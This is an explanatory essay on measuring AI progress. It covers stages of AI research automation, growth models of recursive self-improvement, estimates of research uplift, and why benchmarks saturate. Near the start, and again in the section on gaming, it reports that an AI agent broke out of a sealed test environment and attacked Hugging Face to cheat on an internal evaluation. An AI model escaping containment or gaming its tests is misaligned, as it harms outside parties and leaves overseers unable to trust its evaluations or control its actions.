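# Measuring AI progress: which indicators could show what stage of transformation we are in, and what they miss

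## What the stages are and what an indicator has to do

Indicators of AI progress are measurements people use to judge how capable artificial intelligence is, how fast it is improving, and how far it has changed research and the economy. They include scores on standard tests, the length of the tasks AI systems can finish, the computing power used in training, AI companies' internal records, and growth statistics. They matter because informed people disagree about whether AI is an ordinary technology spreading through the economy, has begun to speed up its own development, or is close to transforming science and growth.

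The disagreement became unusually public in July 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk wrote much the same, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman. He argued that a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, until OpenAI shut them down.

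The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined the singularity in 1993 as the point when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins improving itself, and the acceleration becomes too rapid for humans to predict or control. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) applies this definition and argues that today's systems meet neither condition.

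Developers pretrain a language model by having it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, adjusting its billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. An AI agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop with tools, such as code execution, and feeds the result of each action back to the model. The program holds the goal outside the model and supplies it again at every step.

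Riemer and Peter point out that the weights stay fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Making a smarter model requires another training run, which humans start. They are right, but AI can still speed up AI development without any model editing itself, by doing the work that goes into the next training run. Riemer and Peter grant that models already generate training data and write code, and in principle somebody could measure how much this contributes. Their other objection, that there is "no single ladder" that humans and machines are both climbing, is harder to answer.

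No measurement could settle whether this is "the singularity", because people disagree about what would count as one. In a June 2025 essay, Altman described a gradual transformation in which each new capability soon becomes routine. By that description, almost any advance counts as confirmation. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the word, meant an unmistakable break. Measurement is more useful for narrower questions: who does the work of AI research, whether progress has sped up as a result, and whether the speed-up has reached the rest of science and the economy.

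### Four stages

Those questions suggest a working division into four stages.

1. AI as a tool for researchers. It saves them effort, much as programming languages and spreadsheets did, but people and computing power still set the pace of AI progress.
2. AI speeding up AI research. Progress runs measurably faster than it would without AI's help, while people go on choosing the problems and judging the results.
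3. AI doing nearly all AI research. People supervise, and removing them would slow the work only a little.
4. Science and the whole economy accelerating. Fields far from AI advance faster than before, and so does output.

The stages can overlap or come in another order. A field such as mathematics might accelerate while people still run AI research. Conversely, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes how a company might automate its own research completely and still lack the real-world data to make its systems useful elsewhere. Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a "normal technology", expects delays of this kind. Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* gives the example of self-driving cars, which have to fail on real roads before their developers can correct them, and the public may not accept being exposed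 to those failures.

One stage also does not have to lead to the next. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants repeatedly misunderstood each other because they had different mechanisms in mind. In the first, automation compounds, and AI multiplies research productivity by ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. In the second, automation rises just as far, but each discovery takes more effort than the last, and capabilities level off. In the third, the part of the process that nobody has sped up limits the whole, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. If a fifth of the work stays at human speed, the whole can never go more than five times faster, however fast the rest becomes. In the fourth, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so people stay central even if progress is rapid.

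Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, divides the possibilities into three futures:

- The trend stalls, and today's capabilities spread through the economy anyway.
- Efficiency gains compound: AI does much of AI development, while humans set directions and judge results.
- AI systems become capable of full recursive self-improvement, meaning that they design and build their own successors, and computing power largely sets the pace.

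Anthropic considers the stall unlikely because none of its measurements has yet shown progress slowing, and it thinks things are heading toward the compounding future. It has a commercial interest in that view, though it also reports a sign of Amdahl's law in its own offices, where human review of code has become a bottleneck. Its futures are alternatives to one another, whereas the four stages follow in sequence. A stall could come during the second stage and still leave the economy much changed.

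Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, defines finer stages. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she asks what would happen to a sector if all its people disappeared. AI reaches "adequacy" when output would no longer fall to zero, "parity" when losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people. She applies all three to AI research and to AI production, the chain of chip factories and power plants that AI runs on, which gives six milestones. She sets the threshold for "full automation" of AI research at the point where progress at the leading company would slow by less than 25% if it fired its entire technical staff. These definitions are precise, but no company will run the experiment they describe, so indicators have to stand in for it. Cotra expects adequacy in particular to pass unnoticed,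 because nobody would hand research over to systems that could only just manage it.

### Level, rate and acceleration

Suppose the longest task an AI system can finish, measured by the time a human expert needs for it, takes 1 hour in the first year and 2, 4, 8 and 32 hours in the next four. The level in the fifth year is 32 hours. The rate is the change from one year to the next, and acceleration means that the rate is rising. Measured in hours, the yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 24, so progress accelerates throughout. Measured in doublings, they are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so progress is steady until it accelerates in the last year. That one fast year might be a single jump, so it is a trend break only if the faster rate lasts.

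Whether progress is accelerating therefore depends on whether we measure it in hours or doublings, and the data can't settle which to use. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that measuring a rate requires a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. If hours of task length were that scale, Lewis notes, the step from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress put together. Test scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. This is the missing ladder problem again, applied to measurement. Acceleration can still be a meaningful idea, but anyone who claims it has to say which scale they are using, and the claim is more convincing if it also holds on other scales.

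Even with the scale fixed, it is hard to tell from early data where a curve is going. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double about once per period. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, the exponential keeps doubling at the same pace, and the faster-than-exponential curve takes less time for each doubling.

| Period | S-curve | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
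|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16 | 17.9 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 82 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 399 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 12 | 804 | 4,096 | 11,113 |

Through period 3, a measurement error of ten percent would hide the differences. By period 12 the outcomes have nothing in common.

This follows from the equation for the standard S-curve, in which a quantity *y* grows at a rate of *r·y·(1 − y/K)*, where *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. While *y* is small compared with *K*, the term in brackets is close to 1, so growth is almost exponential. Early observations therefore contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling or the turning point, as *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) points out.

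A forecast from early 2026 shows how dating a turning point can go wrong. METR had found exponential growth in the length of software tasks that AI models complete half the time. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the same data and found that the turning point had already passed, in June 2025. Their curve fit the data more closely than METR's, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because they fitted raw task lengths and METR fitted logarithms. On raw lengths, the few most recent models almost entirely determine the fit. They also said that the data alone could not rule out either shape. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from Astral Codex Ten, recounts how the next model landed far above their curve. That ruled out the June 2025 turning point, but an S-curve with a higher ceiling fits the new data well, and someone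 could draw another after that.

Detecting an acceleration that has already happened is easier. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, tested how well eight curves predicted later data. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Progress had sped up on three of four measures. The best description was a separate, steeper line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The three measures that showed acceleration also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

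### What a good indicator needs

A good indicator measures what people think it measures, can still register further progress, changes early, is hard to game, and can be checked by outsiders. Hardly any indicator meets all five criteria.

Validity is the hardest of these to achieve. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) argues that forecasters extrapolate what is easy to measure rather than what they care about, which is how close AI is to doing AI research itself. OpenAI's GDPval, an expensive set of realistic tasks from many occupations, illustrates the problem. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, models matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Epoch AI concludes that the test misses much of what jobs involve. However, slow adoption could produce the same pattern, and the scores alone are not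 enough to tell the two explanations apart.

A test also needs problems that the best models still fail. When scores cluster near the maximum, the test is saturated. It no longer shows which of the strong models is better, and progress seems to slow because scores can't rise much further. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, went from low single digits to saturation in two years.

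A leading indicator moves before the change people want to detect and a lagging one moves after it, but the earlier signal tends to be less valid. Toner and colleagues count tests of AI research skills as leading, because a system can be capable of a job before anyone uses it for that job. They count records of how AI companies work as lagging, though closer to reality. Hiring figures may lag badly, since a company could sideline its researchers well before it stopped recruiting them. Publication adds further delay. Companies usually announce scores when they release a model, so a much stronger one could already be in use inside the company without any public sign of it. Mogensen and Stockton report in *Beyond benchmarks* that Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal scores on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months.

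Gaming is the subject of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. A number tracks what it is meant to measure only while people behave as usual. When they are rewarded for the number, they look for the easiest way to raise it, which may not improve what it was meant to measure. Programmers paid by the line, for example, would write long programs. Anthropic says that it does not reward staff this way, and that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It still says that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code can become a poor measure even when nobody games them, because AI has made code easy to produce. An AI system may also game its own test, and the break-in at Hugging Face was an attempt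 to do so.

Outsiders are least able to check the most direct evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report on those risks relies substantially on non-public evidence, including the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Companies could report confidentially to a government agency, but Cotra doubts that a small, understaffed office would recognize the signs in time or be believed if it warned others. She prefers public disclosure because nobody yet knows which indicators matter, and working that out requires open debate.

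*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics to address these weaknesses, including how researchers spend their time and what share of research spending goes to computing power. Companies and outsiders are meant to read the metrics together, since a combination can reveal problems that a single metric would miss. For example, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also rise, that is worrying in a way that neither trend would be alone.

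Better data may not settle the disagreement, because each side can fit the same evidence to its own view. Toner and colleagues give the example of models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress saw a limit on general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress saw poor software around the model that someone would soon fix. Cotra proposes that people commit to predictions in advance. She points to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and experienced forecasters predict specific developments six months, a year and five years ahead, including whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Economists can use growth models to make similar predictions for each stage.

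## What growth models say one should see in each stage

Much of the work on AI improving itself uses a version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones used in 1995 to explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant during the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. His explanation was that new ideas get harder to find. The equation implies a different pattern in the data for each of the four stages.

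### The research equation

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms: *A* doubles when reaching a given capability takes half as much compute, or computing power. Let *E* be research effort. Leaving out a constant, Jones's equation is

*improvement in A per year = E^λ · A^(1 − β)*

where ^ means "to the power of". If λ is below 1, extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If β is above 0, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Dividing both sides by *A* turns the left side into a growth rate:

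*growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β*

With constant effort, the fraction shrinks as algorithms improve, so progress slows. Progress stays steady only if effort grows fast enough for the top of the fraction to keep up with the bottom, and the growth rate of *A* then equals λ/β times the growth rate of effort. The ratio λ/β, called *r*, measures the returns to research as the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, effort that grows by 10% a year improves algorithms by about 20% a year.

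While AI is only a tool, then, AI progress should follow the growth of staff and compute, and slow when that growth slows. A one-time improvement in the tool raises the rate of progress only temporarily. If it permanently doubles what every researcher gets done, the growth rate jumps, but *A* then rises faster, which increases the denominator until the rate drifts back to where it was. If progress stays fast in the second stage, when AI is speeding up research, either the tools are still getting better or some other input is growing faster than before.

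### When the loop speeds up

Once AI does the research, research effort *E* depends on *A*. With a fixed stock of chips, doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets twice as many AI researchers work at once, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate then becomes proportional to *A^(λ − β)*. If λ is larger than β (that is, if *r* is above 1), every improvement raises the growth rate, even without more chips or people. If *r* is below 1, progress continues, but each improvement lowers the growth rate. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

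Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can run a second AI researcher. Progress fades if the number of papers needed triples with each further doubling, and accelerates if it grows by half.

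| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (fading) | Months taken | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether its difficulty grows faster than the workforce. In the accelerating case, efficiency would become infinite after eight months if the trend continued, but physical limits would stop it first.

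Software can improve very quickly even when the feedback loop is losing speed. If software doubles in the first month after full automation and *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold improvement in under a year. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Progress would look very fast three months in either way, so the indicator to watch is whether each doubling takes less time than the one before.

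Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, point out that the human population once grew like this. From about 200 million in the year 0, it took 1,100 years to double, then 660, 140, 60 and 40. More people grew more food and also thought of better ways to farm, so output more than doubled when the population did. Davidson et al. expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually in any such system, so they see acceleration as one part of an S-curve.

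### Feedback before full automation

People still do part of the work in the second stage, so the condition needs adjusting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it by adding up two effects of a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency. The gain changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it makes models more capable of helping researchers find it. If the two effects together raise the pace of discovery by more than 1%, progress accelerates with no growth in staff or compute. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where the product doesn't help with the research, the figure has been well below 1%.

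They also put rough numbers on it, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, which means doubling it every five points. From the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they estimate that a point has been worth about 9% since coding agents appeared, which means doubling every eight points. By that estimate the loop was too weak to sustain itself, but they stress that the figure has been rising and that both the data and the model are very uncertain. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists called the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the chain and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

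*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) shows why crossing this threshold may not appear as a bend in the capability curve. Its measure, which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, divides the research gain that each generation of AI passes to the next by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, small improvements grow from one generation to the next. More money, staff or compute can make progress fast while the number is below 1, and progress can still look ordinary after the number rises above 1, because amplification starts slowly and advances only with each new model. With a value of 2, an improvement can double at most once per development cycle, no matter how much research goes on in between. Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark curve is not enough to tell the two situations apart, and that one would have to measure the gain and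 the growing difficulty over several generations of models.

In his model, if companies copy one another's improvements, the whole industry can cross the threshold while every company remains below it. Studying a single company may therefore not reveal the crossing.

### How large the returns are, and what compute does to them

Estimating *r* takes two growth rates, one for efficiency and one for research effort. Forethought collects estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch AI, with the number of researchers usually standing in for effort:

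| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the least reliable. It is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The estimates also count only efficiency, although new capabilities are a large part of AI progress. After allowing for that, and for improvements that multiply one another, Eth and Davidson guessed that *r* for AI software was between 1 and 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5–2 because all of this progress happened while compute was growing.

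That correction matters more than any other number in the calculation. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and bigger experiments may account for some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most AI researchers named how long experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so abundant extra thinking would not speed things up enormously.

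How much this slows the loop depends on how well thinking can replace compute. Write *L* for research labour and *K* for the compute available for experiments. A common assumption, the Cobb–Douglas formula, multiplies them. With equal weights,

*E = √(K · L)*

so four times the labour doubles effort, and there is no ceiling. A more general formula allows for one:

*E = (½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

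Here ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input eventually limits progress, however plentiful the other is. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a ρ of −0.2 means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. Giving the two inputs equal weight reproduces that figure, with an exact ceiling of 2^5, or 32. The table compares the two formulas when compute is fixed and effort translates directly into progress.

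| Labour multiplied by | Speed-up, Cobb–Douglas | Speed-up, ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 |

With ten times the labour, the two columns are too close for almost any real measurement to tell them apart. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, using ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The two versions of their formula gave different results.

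Even without a ceiling, fixed compute weakens the feedback loop. In a Cobb–Douglas model, extra AI researchers add only to labour, so *r* must be multiplied by labour's weight. Epoch AI estimates compute's weight at about two thirds, based on compute's share of research spending. That leaves about a third for labour, which brings all of Epoch AI's estimates of *r* below the threshold.

Eth and Davidson have a good answer to this. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If a rise in *A* doubles both inputs, the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, the original condition returns. The answer fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, which grow to use all the chips a company has. Forethought is hopeful that smaller experiments will be enough, because OpenAI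 predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. However, predicting how a known method will scale is easier than discovering a new method through small experiments.

Training time also slows progress, since a new generation of models may take months to train. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. Overall, Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50% chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

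They are more confident about loops that include hardware. They estimate that, on its own, AI that designs better chips has about a 65% chance of sustaining an acceleration, and that robots that build chip factories have about an 80% chance. If software, chip design and chip production all feed back at once, their *r* values add up, and the estimate rises to 90%. They present these percentages as rough judgements. Outsiders could track these loops with indicators, because the loops would leave visible traces in factories, power supply and investment.

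Combining the models gives each stage a different signature:

| Stage | Where research effort comes from | What the data should show |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | People and compute | Progress follows the growth of staff and compute |
| AI speeding up AI research | People who get more done with AI | Algorithms improve faster than staff and compute can explain, and this lasts only while the AI's help keeps growing |
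| AI doing nearly all AI research | Copies of AI models | Software doublings become shorter or longer even when the number of chips is fixed |
| Science and the economy accelerating | AI throughout science and production | Output and investment grow faster as well as test scores, the pattern that the economist William Nordhaus's tests look for |

### Cotra's calculation of November 2026

The equations can also be used in reverse, to infer from an observed speed-up how much help researchers must be getting. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) starts from the finding in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

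Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while compute still supplies one, algorithms must supply three, which is three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in causing it are both uncertain.

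Next she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that only labour has sped up. These assumptions give the square-root formula, in which labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A two- to threefold speed-up therefore means that researchers are getting 4 to 9 times as much done.

That would be enough at the moment progress doubles, but faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. In Jones's equation, keeping algorithmic progress at three times its old pace requires research effort to grow three times as fast as it used to. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the new speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be around tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. A tenfold uplift means that each researcher works as if ten days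 passed for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many staff would achieve less, because people get in each other's way. Cotra's estimate is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report, though people's impressions of their own productivity are a weak check.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that compute and labour have equal weights. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as Epoch AI estimates, labour has to rise by the cube of the speed-up, and the required increase goes from 4–9 times to 8–27 times. If labour has the weight of two thirds instead, the range falls to about 3–5 times. None of these figures yet includes the allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

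The starting measurement matters as much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range for the overall speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3. With equal weights, and with algorithms responsible for half of earlier progress, an overall speed-up of 1.3 implies a researcher uplift of 2.6, while 3 implies 25. The calculation suggests that a modest overall speed-up requires a much larger one for researchers, but it is too imprecise to show how much larger.

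It also leaves open whether *r* is above the threshold of 1. A tenfold uplift would put Anthropic well into the second stage, but progress could double in either case. Cotra's most dramatic claim, that naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, depends on the acceleration compounding.

### Signs that people named in advance

Several people have tried to write down beforehand what would distinguish a fast path from a slow one. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from early 2025, describes both as stories. On the slow path, AI gets better mainly at self-contained problems with clear answers, speeds up AI researchers by no more than a factor of two, and by 2035 has changed the economy without overturning it. On the fast path, AI takes over most of the innovation in its own development. The essay considers the speed-up of AI research the most important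 sign, but doubts that outsiders would be able to see it. It therefore lists public signs of the fast path as well:

- Reasoning models improve at tasks that have no clear right answer.
- Agents work for hours in open settings such as the internet, and people trust them to.
- Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts who rearrange their work around AI.
- Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically.
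- At least one breakthrough a year matches the arrival of reasoning models.

Major progress on many of these items in 2025, and on nearly all of them in 2026, would indicate the fast path. Cotra's tenfold uplift, if it is even roughly right, is far outside what the slow path predicts. But most of the items concern how useful AI is in general, and those could all come true even if *r* is below 1.

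*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* follows the equation more closely and ranks evidence by strength. Progress that keeps accelerating after chip supply has reached its limits would be strong evidence, since extra compute could not be the cause. So would continued large contributions from academics with a few chips or Chinese companies under export restrictions, or methods found in small experiments that also work in big ones. Large gains in coding speed are weaker evidence because, according to the essay, the main constraint after full automation will probably be judgement about which research to pursue. Evidence about how soon ideas will run out is the weakest, because past progress is a poor guide to ideas that nobody has tried.

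A commenter objected that even the strong evidence might be irrelevant. An explosion may depend on some mental resource that AI can increase and humanity cannot, such as learning from very few experiments. Measuring human research would then be as uninformative as predicting the spread of COVID-19 from the years before the virus existed. The essayist replied that early automated research will probably still resemble human research, with people managing much of it, and that people will be able to measure its returns as it happens.

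Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how fast AI progresses through a series of increasingly high-level research skills: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting strategy. The time AI takes to get from one lower-level skill to the next may give some indication of when it will reach the highest. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, the skills that would matter most to measure. They also suggest watching whether researchers keep moving into new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones.

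### Whether evidence can settle it

The same workshop report, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in January 2026, contains the main objection to all such lists, which is that each side can fit the same evidence to its own view. This is true of AI's successes as well as its failures with a mouse and keyboard. If the share of research tasks that AI can do rises steadily, people who expect an explosion can argue that each automated task helps to automate the next. People who expect a plateau can argue that AI is doing the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so a rapid rise only means that progress will stall sooner. Similarly, if no bottleneck has appeared, there may be none, or it may not have slowed progress yet.

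The objection holds even if experts are open-minded. In the comparison of formulas above, ten times the labour gives a speed-up of 3.2 without a ceiling and 2.8 with one, so two people could accept every measurement made so far and still disagree fortyfold about the speed-up from a million times the labour. But the objection applies mainly to passive observation, and some results would be very hard to reconcile with a plateau, such as software doubling times that kept getting shorter for several years on a fixed stock of chips.

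Epoch AI agrees that existing data are too weak and proposes experiments to get better ones. Its own estimates of *r* rely on incomplete measures of research input. Counting papers on language processing misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which came largely from computer vision. Counting staff and compute at AI companies misses academic research. The output data give only an average rate of progress, which would hide a recent acceleration. Jones also designed his equation for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas in a software explosion they would grow by orders of magnitude.

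One set of experiments would retrain models while changing either the algorithm or the training data, to measure how much apparent software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion driven by algorithms becomes less likely. A second set would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. A third would test whether methods that succeed in small training runs also work in larger ones, since Eth and Davidson's answer to the compute problem depends on this.

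Assigning compute budgets to researchers at random could get around part of CSET's objection. Nobody can yet multiply research labour by a thousand, but cutting compute to a thousandth creates the same imbalance between the two. Progress would fall to 3.2% of its former pace under Cobb–Douglas, and to 1% with ρ at −0.2. A large trial might detect that difference. The results could mislead, because researchers with tiny budgets can still borrow ideas that others found with large ones. Epoch AI also warns that experiments can inherit the flaws of the model behind them, and that testing whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which very few organisations can afford.

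## Benchmark scores: why they saturate and how they are combined into an index

Giving researchers random compute budgets would reveal little unless someone could measure how much better the resulting models were. The growth equations also need a number for how far AI has improved. Researchers usually get that number from benchmarks, which are cheap to run and give every model a score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, defines a benchmark as a combination of test data and a metric that researchers treat as representing some ability. The score measures performance on the test data. Researchers assume that it also reflects the ability, and this assumption becomes harder to defend as scores approach the top of the scale.

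### Three tests that filled up

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at the level of a PhD student. Random guessing scores about 25%. In Epoch AI's records, Anthropic's Claude 2, from July 2023, scored 35%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 49%. A month later o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, reached 60%, and in July 2025 xAI's Grok 4 reached 87%. In two years, scores rose from about 10 points above guessing to about 62, out of a possible 75.

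SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs, took about as long to saturate. CORE-Bench, which gives a model a paper's code and data and asks it to rerun the analysis and get the same findings, took less time. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

CORE-Bench is closer than most tests to the work that could speed up AI research, so its saturation is useful evidence about the second stage. But Anthropic describes reproducing research only as a prerequisite for doing original research. In a reproduction task, other people have already chosen the question, collected the data and written working code, so a model could score 100% without being able to decide which study to run next.

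New tests do not stay hard for long either. METR's measure of task length has no 100% ceiling, but by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, METR was running out of tasks that were long enough.

### Why scores stop rising

The simplest cause of saturation is that a percentage can't exceed 100. Most of this work uses an S-shaped logistic curve to relate a model's chance of success to its ability minus the difficulty of the task. The table uses this curve to show how the score changes as ability rises in equal steps.

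| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | |
| −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point |

A model family that improves at a steady pace will seem to speed up on this test and then slow down. Both changes reflect where the models are on the curve, not the pace of progress.

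The numbers in the left column are log-odds. For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the log-odds are *ln(p / (1 − p))*, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and going from 97% to 98% adds 0.42, because that one point eliminates a third of the model's remaining failures. If the logistic curve is right, the two gains represent about the same increase in ability.

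Errors in the answer key distort scores near the top of the scale. If four of the official answers on a 200-question test are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. A model that scores 97% has made only two real mistakes, assuming it answered the four faulty questions correctly. Correcting the key raises that model's score to 99% and its log-odds by 1.12, almost three times the gain from 97% to 98%, even though the model has not changed. Chance variation also makes an ability estimate from 200 questions about three times as uncertain at 97% as at 50%.

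Leaked questions raise a model's score without raising its ability. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes published tests, often with answers and discussion. A model that can solve half the questions on a test would score 60% if a fifth of them were in its training data and it remembered the answers, because it would get all of those right and half of the rest. The leak would add 0.41 to its apparent ability, measured in log-odds, and the test would saturate sooner than it would from real gains in ability alone. Keeping the questions private helps, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the answer key.

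A company can also fit its models to a test without seeing the questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* notes that developers may run benchmarks throughout a model's development to track its progress. This is sensible, but choosing between versions of a model by their scores partly selects for luck. If a developer has ten equally good versions that would each average 50% on a 200-question test, and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 55%. Versions of one model tend to make similar mistakes, so the real effect should be smaller. Training on tasks that resemble the test has a larger effect, which is harder to judge because the model does get better at those tasks but may not get better at anything else.

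The last cause of saturation is the choice of tasks. A benchmark has to grade thousands of answers, so its designers prefer tasks whose answers a computer can mark, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or a program that can be run against tests. Reinforcement learning also relies on automatic marking, so a task that is easy to put in a benchmark is also easy to train on. The abilities with the most benchmarks are therefore the ones developers can improve fastest, and a wave of saturated tests may partly reflect which tasks can be marked automatically.

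These distortions don't cancel out, because they affect different score ranges. The score ceiling and errors in the answer key hide progress near the top, while leaked questions, tuning to the test and the choice of tasks exaggerate progress at lower scores.

### Joining benchmarks into one scale

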